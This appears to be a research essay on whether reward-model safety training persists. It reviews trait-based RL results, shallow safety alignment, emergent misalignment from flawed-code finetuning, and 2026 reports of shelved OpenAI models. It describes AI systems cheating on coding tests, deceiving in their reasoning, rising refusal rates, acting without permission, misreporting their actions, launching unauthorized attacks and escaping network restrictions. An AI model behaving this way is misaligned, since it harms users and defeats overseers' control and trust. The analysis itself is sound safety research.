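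Some of the extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes in the prediction when an input shifts slightly. Reducing the second part takes no labels, because it only requires checking whether the prediction stays the same. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in some simple models, extra data can at first widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers' error rates on ordinary inputs.

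Training on automatic paraphrases could reduce a reward model's reliance on wording without new labels. But if the model wrongly scores some kind of harmful answer highly, this training would teach it to do so in every wording until somebody labelled an example.

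## Whether safety learned from rewards lasts

A reward model affects a policy only during training. Afterwards, what the policy learned from it is stored only in the policy's own weights, and hostile prompts or later training can undermine it. So the last of the four premises behind Millidge's argument, that the result lasts, requires separate evidence, even if the reward model needed little human feedback.

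The most direct evidence comes from the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026). It tests whether rewarding good behaviour in some kinds of conversation improves behaviour in others, and whether the improvement survives attempts to undo it.

### Rewarding traits instead of answers

The researchers listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks, and corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. A language model then wrote realistic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, with criteria for a good response to each. In one conversation, a user drafting a blog post asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real. A good response withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another citation. The rewards are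 based on these criteria, so the method doesn't depend on people comparing pairs of responses.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. They also ran a version in which the 5% came only from conversations about health.

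| Trait data | Tests | Improved | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | 53 on alignment, safety and health | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19 outside health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

The study's headline figure, improvement on over 80% of the tests, comes from the first row. The second row is better evidence that good behaviour carries over to new subjects, because the training and the tests covered different ones. The health-only model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. It gained 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment, which could be due to chance.

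The gains came mainly from what the judge rewarded, rather than from the conversations. With the trait rewards, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead, it did not improve significantly on any of them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good behaviour share a few underlying tendencies. If so, a simple reward that got a few traits right could improve behaviour in situations nobody had labelled. But their evidence is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. A single factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% when they shuffled the scores at random.

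### How much of the gain is caution

The model trained on all twelve domains also refused more often. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, against 1.5%. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The twelve-domain model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

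This average includes seven tests of traits the model had trained on. Without them, the average gain is about 0.061. On the tests for scheming and for deception in written reasoning, the difference almost disappears once refusals are left out. Refusing can be the right response in these tests, but a model that refuses more hasn't necessarily become more honest.

A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16 tests that use data from real traffic. Its average gain across those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The two groups of tests measure different things, so the gap may have other causes, but 3.6 points is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

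The trait-trained model also improved on software engineering, from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. It isn't obvious why conversations about fairness and caution would help. The study's error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

### Harmful prompts and harmful training

To test persistence, Jagadeesh and colleagues first added instructions that told the models to behave in a certain way. These are average scores on five tests about health and mental health:

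| Added instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Harmful instructions lowered the trait-trained model's scores much less than the other model's, while the helpful instruction raised both models' scores by about the same amount. The trait-trained model had become harder to steer towards harm, but not harder to steer in general. However, all five tests are about health, and the trait data included health conversations, so this experiment doesn't show whether the model would resist harmful instructions on subjects outside its training data.

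The second test was further training on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell:

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training helped only a little on the first two tests, which measure what the harmful training targeted. It helped much more to keep the damage from spreading. Either starting model could have been trained to give bad medical advice, but the trait-trained one would have stayed better behaved on other subjects.

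A serious weakness of the comparison is that the other model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general and have little to do with beneficial traits. The researchers acknowledge this, and in their summary of the study they call the result preliminary and say that further work is needed to separate the two explanations. Repeating the test with the baseline from the first experiment would separate them. The researchers also warn that if training can entrench good behaviour, it might entrench bad behaviour too.

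### How far into a response the change reaches

Safety can also be shallow in the sense that tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-tuned models from two open families, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their pretrained versions. They took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at each token of the answer. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, where the two versions made similar predictions.

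Suppose a policy begins its answer to the spyware request with "Sure" half the time, and gives instructions 90% of the time after that and never otherwise. It gives instructions in 45% of its answers. If training lowers the chance of "Sure" to 0.1% and changes nothing else, that share falls to 0.09%. A judge that scores samples of these answers would find almost nothing wrong, although the policy would still give instructions 90% of the time after "Sure".

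If developers could optimize the RLHF objective perfectly, the policy would also get better at recovering after it starts with "Sure". With the rewards used earlier for this request and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy would go on to give an explained refusal 69% of the time, up from 10%. But reinforcement learning trains on sampled responses, so once the policy says "Sure" only once in 1,000 attempts, only one sample in 1,000 can teach it to recover. Qi and colleagues give essentially this explanation for RLHF. For SFT, they note that people don't naturally write demonstrations that start to give harmful help and then refuse.

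The reward model may therefore have learned that spyware instructions are harmful wherever they appear in a response, while the policy learned mainly how to begin a response. If so, the third premise, that the policy learns what the reward model has learned, fails here, and the policy's safe behavior is less likely to last.

One of two remedies Qi and colleagues propose is to train on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They used 256 of these. For half of the training, the break came at a random point in the first 100 tokens, and for the other half, the examples had no harmful opening. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness. After retraining, the model differed much more from the pretrained one at later tokens, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. So the kind of example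 affected how far into an answer the training changed the model, and a few hundred of the right kind were enough to extend that change.

The other remedy is for people who train the model further for their own purposes. It penalizes changes to the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens than for the rest. On summarizing conversations, a Llama 2 model trained this way scored 50.1, compared with 51.7 after ordinary training, and it kept most of the safety that ordinary training would have lost.

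These measurements come from old 7-billion-parameter models, but later work describes the same pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all give later tokens a weaker training signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the effect from the fact that a response that starts as a refusal nearly always continues as one, which leaves little to learn after the opening. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety tuning as shallow. Its method trains the model to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying, and most of the resulting change occurs around that decision.

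The depth of safety training also varies between methods that use comparisons. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version of DPO that trains in stages. Learning from preferences therefore does not have to produce shallow safety tuning.

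A policy can keep producing a harmful response even when its internal activations distinguish that response from a harmless one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts a response partway through, inserts the kind of marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reads the model's activations. The further a harmful response had gone, the more clearly the activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The model's activations could therefore be used to identify harm fairly well, but ordinary generation made little use of this information.

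### Narrow training with broad effects

The OpenAI study looked for a beneficial counterpart to a harmful effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported the effect in February 2025, and the latest version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests, each with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model never did this on the same questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

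Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. The effect also appeared in a pretrained model with no safety tuning, so safety tuning can't be its only cause.

Their measurements have limits. The main test has only eight questions, GPT-4o judges the answers, and the researchers say the results may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Models also give misaligned answers more often when the format of a question resembles the training data.

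The model could already praise tyranny and give dangerous advice after pretraining. None of the 6,000 examples showed it how to do either, and they only made it more likely to do so. Small amounts of further training can also remove a policy's refusals.

Being able to train a reward model on little data therefore gives no lasting safety advantage by itself. The advantage would last if bringing back harmful behaviour took much more data than training the reward model, but these results suggest that it may take very little. Small datasets can also help the developer. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different narrow task. When small datasets can move a policy in either direction, its safety depends heavily on who trains it last.

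Keeping the judge as a filter on the finished system avoids part of this problem, because training the policy doesn't change a separate classifier. This protects a service the developer runs, but not a model whose weights anyone can download and use without the filter.

### Deployed models in late 2026

The OpenAI study also tested models already in use. Scores for beneficial traits rose from o3, released in April 2025, to GPT-5 Thinking and then to GPT-5.5 Thinking, released in April 2026. Corrigibility and openness about the model's own reasoning remained relatively weak. Trait training improved both in the experimental model but didn't fix either. The model's corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468, and its rate of misbehavior in a test of deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%.

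Similar weaknesses kept a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes did work it had no permission to do and did not always describe its actions accurately. Internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, since a model that works around obstacles may also work around limits.

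Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, the already released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains. In a separate incident on 20 September, an unreleased research model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

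Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate why the model had become worse. None of these accounts traces the problem to the data used to train a reward model. The cause could equally be what the rewards encouraged, the longer tasks the model trained on, or something else.
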